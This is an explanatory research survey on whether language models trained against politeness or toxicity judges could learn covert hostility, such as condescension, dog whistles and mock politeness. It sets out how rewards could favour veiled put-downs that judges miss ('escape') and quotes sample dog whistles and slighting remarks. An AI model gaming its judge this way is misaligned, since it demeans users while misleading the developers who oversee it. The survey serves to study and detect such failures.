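# Can models trained against politeness judges learn covert hostility?

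## Politeness scores as a training signal, and what they can miss

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, including insults and put-downs. Its developers then train it further to give useful, safe and civil answers. People used to do most of the grading in that later stage, but Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jev-as-a-Reward* that safety training increasingly relies on automated judges. A judge is a program that reads an answer and returns a score, which training uses as a reward. A politeness judge scores tone or wording, for example courtesy or the absence of toxic language.

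Training a model against a politeness judge can change its tone. It is harder to establish whether the training also removes hostility, because polite text can still convey contempt.

### From a score to a reward

The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes several answers, and the judge scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scored answers more likely and lower-scored ones less likely. It uses only these scores, with no ideal answers for the model to copy. Lee and colleagues used eight answers per prompt and 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, so the judge scored 76,800 answers in a single run.

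Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score and, in its standard form, divides by the spread of scores within the group. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges in training, counts such groups. Otherwise, training reinforces a successful answer most strongly when success is rare in its group. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, and a group of eight, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives the strength of reinforcement for an accepted answer as √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the fraction of answers that the judge accepts. This strength is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer in the group and about 0.35 for each accepted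 answer when it accepts seven.

Many judges are classifiers, models trained on human-labeled texts to output a score. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the reward for a whole answer is one minus Perspective's toxicity score.

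The other common judge is a language model given written instructions and a text to grade. The instructions can be very short. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives Perspective's definition of toxicity, asks whether a comment is toxic, and allows the answers A for yes and B for no. Some judges score a text on several criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes. Courtesy may be one of the criteria, along with accuracy and helpfulness.

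In preference training, people or judges choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a scoring model, called a reward model, to those choices. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, fit theirs by minimising −log σ(R(w) − R(l)). R(w) and R(l) are the scores of the winning and losing answers, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so the quantity shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. The score can reflect anything that influenced the choices, including tone.

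Researchers also look inside models using probes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as anger, from the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, rewarded a dialogue model directly for politeness, using a classifier's score from 0 to 1. They subtracted 0.5 from the score, so that training made replies scored as polite more likely and replies scored as rude less likely. Human raters put the trained model's politeness at 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 3.11 for the model without this training. The raters saw no loss in the quality of the dialogue, but Niu and Bansal did not ask them about condescension.

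### The same message, rude and courteous

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to sign up for a statistics course. One reply is "You're too dim for statistics. Don't bother." Another is "Thank you so much for asking! Statistics can be rather demanding, and there's no shame in choosing something better suited to someone like you." Both replies tell the person, in different tones, that they are not clever enough.

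The rude reply is an example of overt hostility, meaning insult, threat or contempt that shows in the wording. The courteous one is an example of covert hostility, which is contempt, belittlement or exclusion that informed readers recognise even though the wording is courteous or neutral. A put-down can depend on who is speaking to whom, and a reader who doesn't know that may take it for kindness. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies one variety, mock politeness, which it describes as "polite in form but hostile in function".

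Manipulation means steering what people believe or do by deceiving them, or by exploiting their guilt, fear or vanity, instead of giving them honest reasons. It need not involve contempt, and its tone is often warm. For example, a chatbot that writes "I'd be so sad if you left now" to a user who wants to end the conversation is using guilt without demeaning the user.

Covert hostility is defined by what the text conveys to its readers, whatever the writer's state of mind. A model can therefore produce it without any feeling or plan, much as it can produce a sad poem. People often condescend to one another in writing, so a model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn to do the same.

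*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rude tone and intolerant content appear separately in internet memes. Three annotators labeled 2,030 memes for incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, and separately for intolerance, content that attacks groups or pluralism. Half the memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were rude but tolerant, and 6% were intolerant in a civil tone. A judge that detected tone perfectly but nothing else would thus have passed about one in six of the intolerant memes (6% out of 37%), and nearly a third of the memes it flagged (13% out of 44%) would have been merely rude. These proportions come from a benchmark of hateful memes and can't be applied to chatbots. Also, nobody made the memes to please a politeness judge, whereas a model trained against one is under pressure to do so.

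A judge's scores depend heavily on its instructions. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, used the language model GPT-4o to grade the politeness of rewritten text. Their prompt lists greetings, thanks, apologies and softened phrasing as cues that raise the score, and curtness as a cue that lowers it. It also tells the judge not to "infer sarcasm or hostility unless it is explicit in the wording". That rule is sensible for measuring how polite a request sounds, which was its purpose, and An and colleagues used the judge only for evaluation. If the same prompt were used to generate a reward, covert hostility would go unpenalized. The courteous reply about statistics would even score higher because of its thanks and its "rather".

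By contrast, the toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) expressly covers coded language and "seemingly neutral statements that serve to marginalize or harm specific groups". But a judge must also be able to recognise such statements, and models vary widely in this ability. When Kang and colleagues asked models to sort lines from a Chinese palace drama into genuine politeness, mock politeness and overt impoliteness, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash were right 89.6% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small model that would be cheap to run as a judge, scored 32.1%, about the same as guessing.

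Perspective API has less context than any of these models had, since it scores a short text without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which relies on background knowledge. They also found 29 papers that used it to filter text before training and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If one tool does both jobs, the evaluation won't reveal its errors, because the model inherits them and the same tool then scores the model. The same problem arises when a politeness judge both supplies the reward and measures the result.

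### Disappearance, concentration and escape

A judge's miss rate is the share of hostile or harmful texts that it passes as acceptable, and its blind spot is the kinds of text that it regularly passes. In the best case, training against the judge eliminates all hostility, including the forms in the blind spot. Concentration is a partial success: hostility falls overall, but a larger share of what remains lies in the blind spot. Under escape, the amount of hostility in the blind spot grows during training. Lee and colleagues distinguished concentration from escape for judges of harmful content and observed both in their experiments, and the distinction applies equally well to hostility.

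An invented example shows the difference. Each row describes 1,000 replies.

| | Hostile replies | Caught by the judge | Passed by the judge | Share of hostile replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| After: disappearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| After: concentration | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After: escape | 80 | 20 | 60 | 75% |

The number of hostile replies the judge catches falls from 160 to 20 under both concentration and escape, so a developer who followed only the judge's verdicts could not tell the two apart. Total hostility is not a much better guide, since it also drops steeply in both cases, to 40 under concentration and 80 under escape. Yet under escape, the number of hostile replies that pass the judge and reach users rises from 40 to 60.

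The share of hostility that the judge passes can also mislead. Under concentration it rises from 20% to 50%, which looks like a failure, although the number of hostile replies that pass has halved from 40 to 20. Reporting only the number would omit that the judge now accepts half of the remaining hostility, which leaves further training against the same judge with less to correct. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both figures, as measured by two reference judges that play no part in the reward. Human readers also have to check the reference judges, which may have the same blind spot.

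The share of hostile replies that the judge passes is also its miss rate on the model's replies. In the example, this rate rises from 20% to 75% because the mix of replies changes, even though the judge stays the same. A miss rate measured before training, however carefully, may be badly out of date by the end.

### When training would favour covert hostility

For training to reinforce covert hostility at the expense of ordinary courtesy, two conditions must hold. The model must sometimes produce covert hostility, since training of this kind can only strengthen what the model writes. And covert hostility must earn more than the courteous alternatives. (*Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines a similar pair of conditions in a measure called exposure: how often a model produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.)

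The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose that every prompt draws the same mix of replies as in the first row of the table, and that the judge gives the 40 passed hostile replies the same score as the 800 harmless ones. If training removes the 160 caught replies and leaves the rest in proportion, covertly hostile replies rise from 40 to about 48 per 1,000 (40 of 840), only because there are fewer replies in total. Removing the caught replies can't raise the rate any further, so reaching 60 requires some other change.

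That could happen without any advantage over courtesy if some prompts get no courteous answer at all. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so when a provocative question draws six insults and two veiled put-downs, the put-downs win by default. Otherwise covert hostility needs a higher score than respectful replies, and the gap can be small. Take three veiled put-downs with a score of 0.9 and five respectful replies with 0.8. Once GRPO has divided by the spread, each put-down gets a push of about +1.2 and each respectful reply about −0.7, the same as if the respectful replies had scored 0.1. (Some versions of the method leave out the division, and small gaps then stay small.)

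Niu and Bansal found that the words that earned their model its reward included "smart", "sir" and "sorry". A patronising reply can contain many such words, while a respectful one can be brief and plain. Their classifier could also give plain sentences low scores. It gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10. An error by a 2018 classifier proves little about current judges, but the prompt used by An and colleagues also rewards thanks and softened phrasing.

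But a politeness judge doesn't reward contempt itself. A reply that thanks the user and then gives good advice about the statistics course contains the same politeness markers, and it should score higher if the judge also rates helpfulness. Covert hostility would be rewarded more than respectful replies only if something linked contempt to the reward. The judge might penalise plain speech so heavily that candid, respectful answers score below patronising ones. Or another part of the reward might favour agreement with the user, even when the user has just expressed a prejudice.

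## Dog whistles and coded words on moderated platforms

People who want to express contempt in public often have a reason to hide it and an audience that will understand them anyway. They can use a dog whistle, an expression with an ordinary meaning for the general public and a second, often hostile, meaning for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley spoke of ending "the cosmopolitan experiment". Most listeners understand "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, but some antisemites understand it to mean Jewish.

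The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready have described how this works. A dog whistle carries a message and also a clue to what sort of person is speaking. Insiders pick up both, and from the two together they work out the coded meaning. Outsiders notice only the message and take it literally. If anyone objects, the speaker can say that the literal meaning was the only one intended, and the sentence alone can't prove otherwise. It may even be true, since people sometimes repeat a dog whistle without knowing what it means to insiders. (A condescending compliment needs no code of this kind, because its target can usually hear the slight.)

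A dog whistle stops working once outsiders recognize it. In 1988 an advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on furlough. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that very conservative speakers in Congress used Horton's name in 1988, but more liberal speakers soon took it over, and it no longer worked as a code. Insiders then need a new expression, so any list of dog whistles goes out of date.

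### Early tests of language models

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English-language dog whistles, mostly American, from academic work, news coverage, blogs and community-run wikis. Each entry has an explanation from a linked source and at least one real example. The researchers were outsiders to nearly all the groups that use these terms, and they couldn't ask insiders to check the entries, because insiders have little reason to reveal a code that still works.

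They then asked GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, what the terms meant, using 12 versions of the question, and one of them read all 5,760 answers. Without any hint, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers. When the prompt defined a dog whistle and asked what the term "secretly" means, it did so in 54.3%. For four in five terms, at least one version of the question produced the right meaning. The model could often supply the meaning but seldom did unless the prompt suggested there was something to find, and a judge told only to check whether a text is rude gets no such suggestion.

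GPT-3's results also varied with the kind of term. It correctly explained terms from politics and other formal speech 56.0% of the time, but terms from the internet only 29.4% of the time. It correctly explained racist terms 53.2% of the time and transphobic terms 22.9% of the time. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that some terms were rarer in the training data, or too recent.

In another experiment, they took 237 hateful sentence templates, such as one calling a group "disgusting", and filled in the group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, gave the dog-whistle versions lower toxicity scores on average. The sentences are all rude whichever term is used, so the experiment tested whether hiding the target lowers the score, not whether courteous wording does. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary names, especially antisemitic slurs.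 A model rewarded for low scores would therefore often have received a higher reward for using an antisemitic slur than for using the word "Jewish" in the same hateful sentence.

A list of suspicious words wouldn't solve the problem, because most dog whistles also have innocent uses. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit and the records of the US Congress for the glossary's terms and found about seven million matches. They had GPT-4 judge three times whether each use in a sample of about 100,000 was coded, and kept only the cases where its answer stayed the same. This left 16,550 coded examples of 298 terms, or roughly one in six of the sampled matches. The true share may well be higher, since the method discarded some real examples to improve accuracy. Even so, a judge that penalised every use of these words would penalise a good deal of innocent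 text.

The researchers checked 400 of the examples by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. In most of the errors, the speaker used a term in its coded sense without meaning to attack anyone. In one, a congresswoman warned that Muslims feared a war on Islam. A judge that can't tell such a warning from an attack would discourage a model from discussing prejudice at all.

Kruk and colleagues also tested models and 62 crowdworkers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The models saw a few worked examples first, and the crowdworkers chose terms and definitions from a list. The table gives their accuracy on three tasks.

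| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a dog whistle | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Pick it out | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The gap between the first two rows reflects many cases in which a model correctly reported a dog whistle but pointed to some other provocative phrase in the sentence. A judge could therefore reach the right verdict because of the heated language around a dog whistle, then miss the same dog whistle in a calm paragraph. The crowdworkers' scores are low because most people don't recognize dog whistles. If developers use similar raters for preference training, those raters may miss many of the dog whistles that an automated judge would miss.

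Finding dog whistles that nobody has listed is harder still. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several systems a collection of posts and a fifth of the known terms that occurred in it, and asked for the rest. They scored the systems by F0.5, which combines the share of proposed terms that are correct with the share of hidden terms found, and gives more weight to the first. The best system scored 23.29 out of 100 on Reddit posts, all of which had been chosen because they contained a dog whistle. It scored 5.70 on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 4.63 on posts from Twitter.

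The systems missed emoji, recent coinages and phrases with common innocent uses. On Gab, the best version first discarded every post that a hate-speech classifier rated harmless, and then found mostly open slurs. Sasse and colleagues think the classifier partly caused this. A developer who looks for covert hostility only among answers that a toxicity judge has flagged would make the same mistake. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, however, because the largest language model in the study had only 13 billion parameters.

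### Recognition in 2026

More recent models do well at detecting whether a post contains coded language, though they still miss many cases. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators found coded language in 44.8% of them. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 classified the posts with 78.5% to 82.2% accuracy, while always answering "no code" would have scored 55.2%. When the prompt also described 11 ways of encoding a meaning, accuracy rose to between 82.8% and 84.3%.

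The averages don't show that GPT-5.4 was worse at catching posts that gave an existing expression a new meaning, as many dog whistles do. With the plain prompt, it caught 56.2% of these posts, compared with 79.5% of those that altered a word's spelling or characters. The longer prompt raised the figures to 71.1% and 94.0%, but the model still missed more than a quarter of the posts whose wording looked normal. There were only 128 such posts, and stronger models have come out since.

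The same models had more trouble with 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded. With the plain prompt, their accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 71.9%, so the weakest result was barely better than guessing. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B was the most reliable when it reported a code. In training, each false alarm would penalise an innocent answer.

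These tests cover coded language of every kind. Much of it is harmless, and some of it protects people, such as members of minorities who want to discuss sensitive subjects without attracting abuse. A judge of hostility would have to notice the code, work out what it means and decide whether that meaning is hostile. Firoozfar and colleagues tested only whether models could detect and locate the code, and they recommend leaving judgments of harm to other models or human reviewers.

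### Whether moderation changes vocabulary

Social media users believe that they need codes to get past filters. Researchers call these codes algospeak. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), a University of Illinois interview about language on TikTok, includes examples such as a corn emoji for "porn" and a picture of a tooth for "white". The interview doesn't measure how much users' vocabulary changed after any particular rule took effect.

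In a racist campaign known as Operation Google, some Twitter users replaced the names of groups with those of technology products, for example writing "Googles" for Black Americans. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, describe the campaign as an attempt to evade both the platforms' abuse policies and automatic detection by systems such as Google's Conversation AI. They studied people who were already using the code, so their data are good evidence of substitution but, again, give no rate before and after enforcement.

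Instagram provides such a comparison, though it concerns eating disorders rather than hatred. In 2012 it banned several hashtags that promoted these disorders, and users began to misspell the tags. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) traced 17 of the original tags and 672 variants through 2.4 million posts. After the ban, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points. On Twitter, which had no such ban, the share did not change significantly, but the sample was only 4,043 tweets.

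The variants' share would also rise through concentration, if people stopped using the banned tags and the variants stayed as common as before. But over the next two years the variants also moved further from the original spellings, which suggests that users kept inventing new ones. Newcomers were the main source of the new variants. Each wave of new members brought more of them, while individual members tended to return to standard spellings the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues point out that some of the newcomers may have been banned users with new accounts.

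Posts tagged with the new spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than those of the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), a summary of an earlier study of the same ban. This comparison doesn't prove that the ban made anyone's posts darker, because people with more severe problems may have been more determined to keep posting.

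Enforcement on Reddit had different results. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) found that misogynistic language in one community and racist language in another stayed at about the same level after Reddit restricted the communities without closing them. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reported that after Reddit closed many communities, 15.6% of their core users left the site. The average toxicity of those who stayed fell by 4.08%, though some became more toxic. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) found that after a community was banned, its ordinary members often used less of its special vocabulary while posting as much as before.

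One reason for the difference may be that the platforms punished different things. Instagram banned particular spellings, so users could get round the ban with a new spelling. Reddit closed whole communities, and changing a few words would not have reopened them. A politeness judge is more like Instagram's ban, because it scores each text by its wording.

Part of the measured fall in hostile language on Reddit may also come from users switching to new coded words. A count based on a community's old vocabulary can't detect these words, and a toxicity classifier may miss them too. The studies don't show that users made this switch, but they can't rule it out. A developer who measures a trained model's hostility with a word list or a toxicity score has the same problem.

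### Which of these conditions a model in training shares

People on Instagram wanted to share the banned material, had some idea of what the ban covered, and could think of new spellings that their readers understood. A model trained against a politeness judge resembles them in only some of these ways.

When asked for examples of dog whistles, GPT-3 produced 153 of the 340 in the glossary. Mendelsohn and colleagues think its training data probably included extremist posts or articles that explain the terms. But producing a dog whistle on request is different from using one unprompted in an answer about a statistics course, where training could reinforce it. A model might also repeat a dog whistle from its training data much as an unwitting speaker does. That would keep the term in circulation but gives no reason to expect it to become more common.

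The model also gets far better feedback than most platform users, who have to infer the rules from posts that disappear or attract few views. In a training run, a judge scores every answer, so if a coded phrase scored higher than the alternatives, training would have many chances to reinforce it.

A racist whose insult is deleted still wants to insult someone, so a coded insult is the natural replacement. A model trained only against a politeness judge lacks that motive, because an ordinary civil answer scores as well as a coded insult.

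Training against a politeness judge also provides no audience that rewards the hidden meaning. On Instagram, by contrast, posts with more heavily altered tags got slightly more likes. A judge that misses a code scores the text on its literal meaning, and a judge that recognises the code lowers the score, so the hidden contempt never raises it. New codes are even less likely to arise this way, because a code works only if writer and readers share it, and a judge that sees one answer at a time can't learn what a newly coined term means. The model would have to rely on codes from its training data, and a judge trained on similar data may know many of them.

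A user can supply both missing conditions. Someone who asks for a slogan against immigrants has already chosen the message and will understand a coded version of it. If the reward combines a politeness score with the user's approval, a dog whistle can do well on both, while a refusal displeases the user and an open slur lowers the politeness score. Developers can also create the demand directly by rewarding a model for veiled hostility, as one later experiment did. Without that reward, coded replies would be most likely to increase on prompts like the request for a slogan, and a test that used only neutral questions could miss the increase.

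## Microaggressions, condescension and mock politeness

People often talk down to others without noticing, even while trying to be kind. Unlike a dog whistle, condescension doesn't require a code or a speaker who is hiding something.

The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined the word "microaggression" in 1970 for the small, everyday slights that Black Americans experienced. The psychologist Derald Wing Sue later popularised the term and applied it to other marginalised groups. His definition includes slights that the speaker doesn't intend. Condescension can be aimed at anyone. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) says it occurs when the speaker assumes they have higher status than the listener, but the listener assumes otherwise. A remark that is friendly between friends can therefore sound condescending from a customer to a shop assistant.

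### How a courteous sentence can demean

*Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019) includes the example "For a female, you've got backbone." The remark is worded as a compliment, but "for a female" sets a low standard, as "for a beginner" does in "for a beginner, you play well". The remark only works as praise if women usually lack backbone. The speaker presupposes this, taking it for granted without stating it.

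Presuppositions are awkward to challenge. If the woman answers "No, I haven't", she rejects the compliment but not the low opinion of women. To reject that opinion, she has to interrupt the conversation and object to something that nobody quite said, and she may look ungrateful. Removing the first three words would remove the insult and keep the praise, but a judge that rewards compliments could give both versions a good score.

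A milder example comes from news coverage of vulnerable groups, which Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2020), in *Don't Patronize Me!*, searched for condescension: "They also have the right to love." The sentence is true, and the writer is plainly on the group's side. However, people seldom mention a right unless someone has questioned it, and "also" compares "them" with people whose right nobody doubts. The writer seems to be granting a permission that was never theirs to grant. The problem is easier to hear if "they" becomes "dentists". (In a country that forbids some disabled people to marry, the same sentence could be a reasonable protest.)

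Unneeded help can also demean. "I'll go through this slowly for you" is considerate if the listener has asked for it, but saying it to an accountant about a balance sheet implies that she can't do her job. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues also include admiration for people's hardship, as in "refugees are wonderful people", which praises a whole group for its misfortune and overlooks the individuals in it. A chatbot could make either mistake, for instance by explaining the basics to an expert or calling a disabled user inspiring for having a job.

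Exaggerated courtesy works differently, and politeness theory helps explain it. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued in 1987 that people want others to approve of them and also want to be free from interference. Compliments and friendly interest serve the first wish, while hedges, apologies and indirect phrasing serve the second. In their account, how much politeness a request calls for depends on the sum of the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and the size of the imposition.

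Suppose a man asks his wife, "Might I possibly trouble you, if it isn't too great an imposition, to pass the salt?" The favor is small, and the two are close and roughly equal in power, so she will look for a reason for the excessive courtesy and may find it in that morning's quarrel. This is the mock politeness that the linguist Jonathan Culpeper has described. Unlike most condescension, it is usually deliberate, and the speaker wants the listener to notice. A judge given only the request has no information about the quarrel and may score the request higher for its excessive courtesy.

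Excessive courtesy isn't always hostile, and people may like it. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three language models, including GPT-4o, to give feedback on performances such as a presentation. The models relied too much on hedging and distance, even where people tended to be warm. Zhao and Hawkins suggest this could seem cold or insincere, yet human raters preferred the models' replies in 66% of trials. The raters were judging imagined scenes, so the study doesn't show how someone would feel on receiving such feedback. But if raters in preference training have the same taste, the training would reinforce this style.

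### How researchers label and detect it

Pérez-Almendros and colleagues collected 10,637 paragraphs from news stories in 20 countries that mentioned groups such as refugees, homeless people and poor families. Two annotators with relevant expertise marked each paragraph as condescending, not condescending or borderline. They agreed on 86% of the paragraphs, but most paragraphs contained nothing condescending, so even careless readers would often have agreed. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators disagreed about 1,457 paragraphs, more than the 995 that the final dataset counts as condescending.

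Wang and Potts used Reddit exchanges in which one user quoted another and appeared to call the quoted words condescending. Crowdworkers judged that about two-thirds of the replies really made that accusation. The dataset therefore includes condescension only if someone complained about it.

To study implicit hate speech, *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) took tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and filtered out most of the openly offensive ones. Three crowdworkers labeled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of them. Breitfeller and colleagues took 1,300 reports from a website where people describe microaggressions they have experienced, and sorted them into four themes, such as attributing a stereotype to someone.

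The table shows how well readers agreed in each study and how well the best system did. F1 gives equal weight to the share of flagged texts that are target texts and the share of target texts the system finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Study | Labeled texts | Agreement | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Potts | 4,992 Reddit exchanges | 0.59 | 70.8 |
| Breitfeller and colleagues | 1,300 reports of microaggressions | 0.46 | 44.3 |
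| Pérez-Almendros and colleagues | 10,637 news paragraphs | 0.41 | 70.6 |
| ElSherief and colleagues | 19,112 tweets | 0.62 | 70.4 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because ElSherief and colleagues used a different statistic to measure agreement, and the figures for Breitfeller and colleagues refer to the choice of theme.

The best system for news paragraphs missed 31% of the condescending ones. It did worst on admiration for hardship, with an F1 of 20.5, although human annotators agreed most on that category. The category had only 64 examples, so a lack of training data may explain much of the failure. In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that ElSherief and colleagues' best system missed, 19 conveyed hate by linking statements that are harmless on their own, as in "I like him and he's white".

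Context also helps systems detect condescension. On a test with 20 ordinary comments for each condescending one, Wang and Potts raised their system's F1 from 65.0 to 68.4 by adding the text before the quoted words. A judge that reads a chatbot's answer without the user's message lacks this kind of evidence, so it can't tell, for example, whether the user asked for a simple explanation.

These systems are now out of date. Progress was slow at first. *SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) reports that the best of 77 teams in a contest to detect condescension in news reached an F1 of 65.1, against 49.1 for a standard model. Researchers then turned to larger models. *PclGPT* (2024) trained a language model for the task, using the Reddit and news collections and a new Chinese one.

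The strongest models of 2026 do much better on mock politeness. In the palace-drama test by Kang and colleagues, they were correct about nine times in ten. But scriptwriters want the audience to catch the insult. Unintended condescension in an otherwise helpful answer may be harder to spot, so these scores could overstate how well the same models would judge chatbot replies.

Microaggressions are so rare that even a judge that is right nine times in ten would mostly flag harmless posts. Breitfeller and colleagues found six microaggressions, or 3%, in 200 random posts from Reddit communities where gender often comes up. Suppose a judge catches 90% of microaggressions and wrongly flags 10% of other posts. In 1,000 such posts, it would catch 27 of the 30 microaggressions and flag 97 harmless posts. If its verdicts were used as a training reward, most of the penalties would fall on harmless text.

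### Slights that tone scores miss

Breitfeller and colleagues also ran microaggressions through Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. The seven examples they list scored between 0.07 and 0.27. The remark about backbone scored 0.12, so a reward of one minus the toxicity score would give it 0.88.

Scores for positive and negative wording can be even more misleading. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues, 2021) applied a sentiment tool based largely on word lists to about 43,000 comments on a Canadian newspaper's opinion articles. On a scale from −1 to 1, openly hostile comments averaged −0.18, condescending ones −0.04 and healthy ones 0.04. Sarcastic comments had the highest average, at 0.10. A reward based on this tool would slightly favour sarcasm over good-faith discussion. A language model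 would probably be a better judge than a word list.

Similar failures occurred in a deployed system. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) describes ParityBOT, a program that scanned tweets sent to women candidates during elections in Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The bot posted an encouraging message when Perspective API gave a tweet a very high toxicity score.

Opponents of Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, called her "Climate Barbie". Perspective scored the phrase 0.06, and only 24 of the 471 tweets that contained it scored above 0.9. The results were similar for "Cindy", a belittling name for New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern (24 of 685), and for "Commala", a mocking version of Kamala Harris's first name (14 of 589). "Cindy" and "Barbie" are pleasant enough words that become demeaning when used for these politicians.

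Comer and colleagues write that many microaggressions use positive language, but they measured only these nicknames. They also set a very strict threshold to keep the bot from posting too often, and a lower one would probably have caught more of the tweets. A tweet containing a nickname wasn't necessarily an attack, since someone who wrote "stop calling her Climate Barbie" would have used the phrase too.

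### Committing a microaggression and recounting one

A judge faces the same difficulty when people describe a slight. A woman who tells others that someone said "You're too pretty for a Black girl" to her has to repeat the microaggression. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, point out that moderation systems often leave the original remarks online and remove posts recounting them.

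Researchers collected 2,000 posts that commit microaggressions against Black people and 1,264 that recount them, and their best classifier told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy. Words such as "friend", "manager" and "office" suggested that a post was recounting a microaggression, whereas "why" often introduced a question based on a stereotype. The classifier's task was easier than a judge's, however, because it didn't have to find microaggressions among ordinary posts. The researchers also used different search terms for the two sets of posts, including "As a black woman" for the accounts, and mostly searched different forums, so the classifier may have learned to recognise these differences.

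A judge that confuses quoting a slight with making one would penalise a chatbot for helping an employee write a complaint that quotes a colleague's remark. A developer who counted such quotations as slights would overestimate how often the chatbot demeans people.

### The dispute over the concept

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published the best-known criticism of microaggression research in 2017. He accepted that subtle prejudice exists and that slights can hurt. But he argued that researchers had defined microaggressions so loosely that almost any awkward remark could count, and that whether an ambiguous remark counted depended on who heard it. He also saw little good evidence that the people who make such remarks are prejudiced, or that the remarks damage mental health. He recommended halting microaggression training programs until the evidence improved.

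Sue replied that microaggressions are about people's lived experience, which Lilienfeld's standards of evidence could miss. The psychologist Monnica Williams gave a more empirical answer in 2020, citing research in which White students who said they were more likely to make such remarks also scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. This is evidence that the remarks and prejudice are correlated, though it can't show that any particular remark was prejudiced.

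Breitfeller and colleagues regard their annotators' agreement of 0.46 as a reply to the charge that the concept is too subjective, but it is a weak reply because the annotators were sorting remarks that somebody had already reported as microaggressions. Their agreement doesn't show that readers can agree on what counts as a microaggression. Gunturi and colleagues tested this more directly and found a kappa of 0.77. Their participants had worked through examples with the researchers beforehand, so the result shows that people can learn to apply a common standard, though Lilienfeld could still question whether it is the right one.

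A reader's background affects whether they see a remark as a microaggression. Gunturi and colleagues showed six Black and nine non-Black participants a post that asked why Black people are so good at sports and suggested that they "must be naturally athletic". All the Black participants called it a microaggression because it credits Black people's bodies and not their hard work. Two of the non-Black participants didn't, because the description sounded positive.

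But group membership is only a rough guide to who will find a remark offensive. Breitfeller and colleagues expected women and non-binary people to find sexist microaggressions more offensive than men did. This was true on average, but many of the remarks offended men more. Two programs, one trained to find posts that offended women more than men and the other to find offensive posts in general, turned up about the same number of microaggressions.

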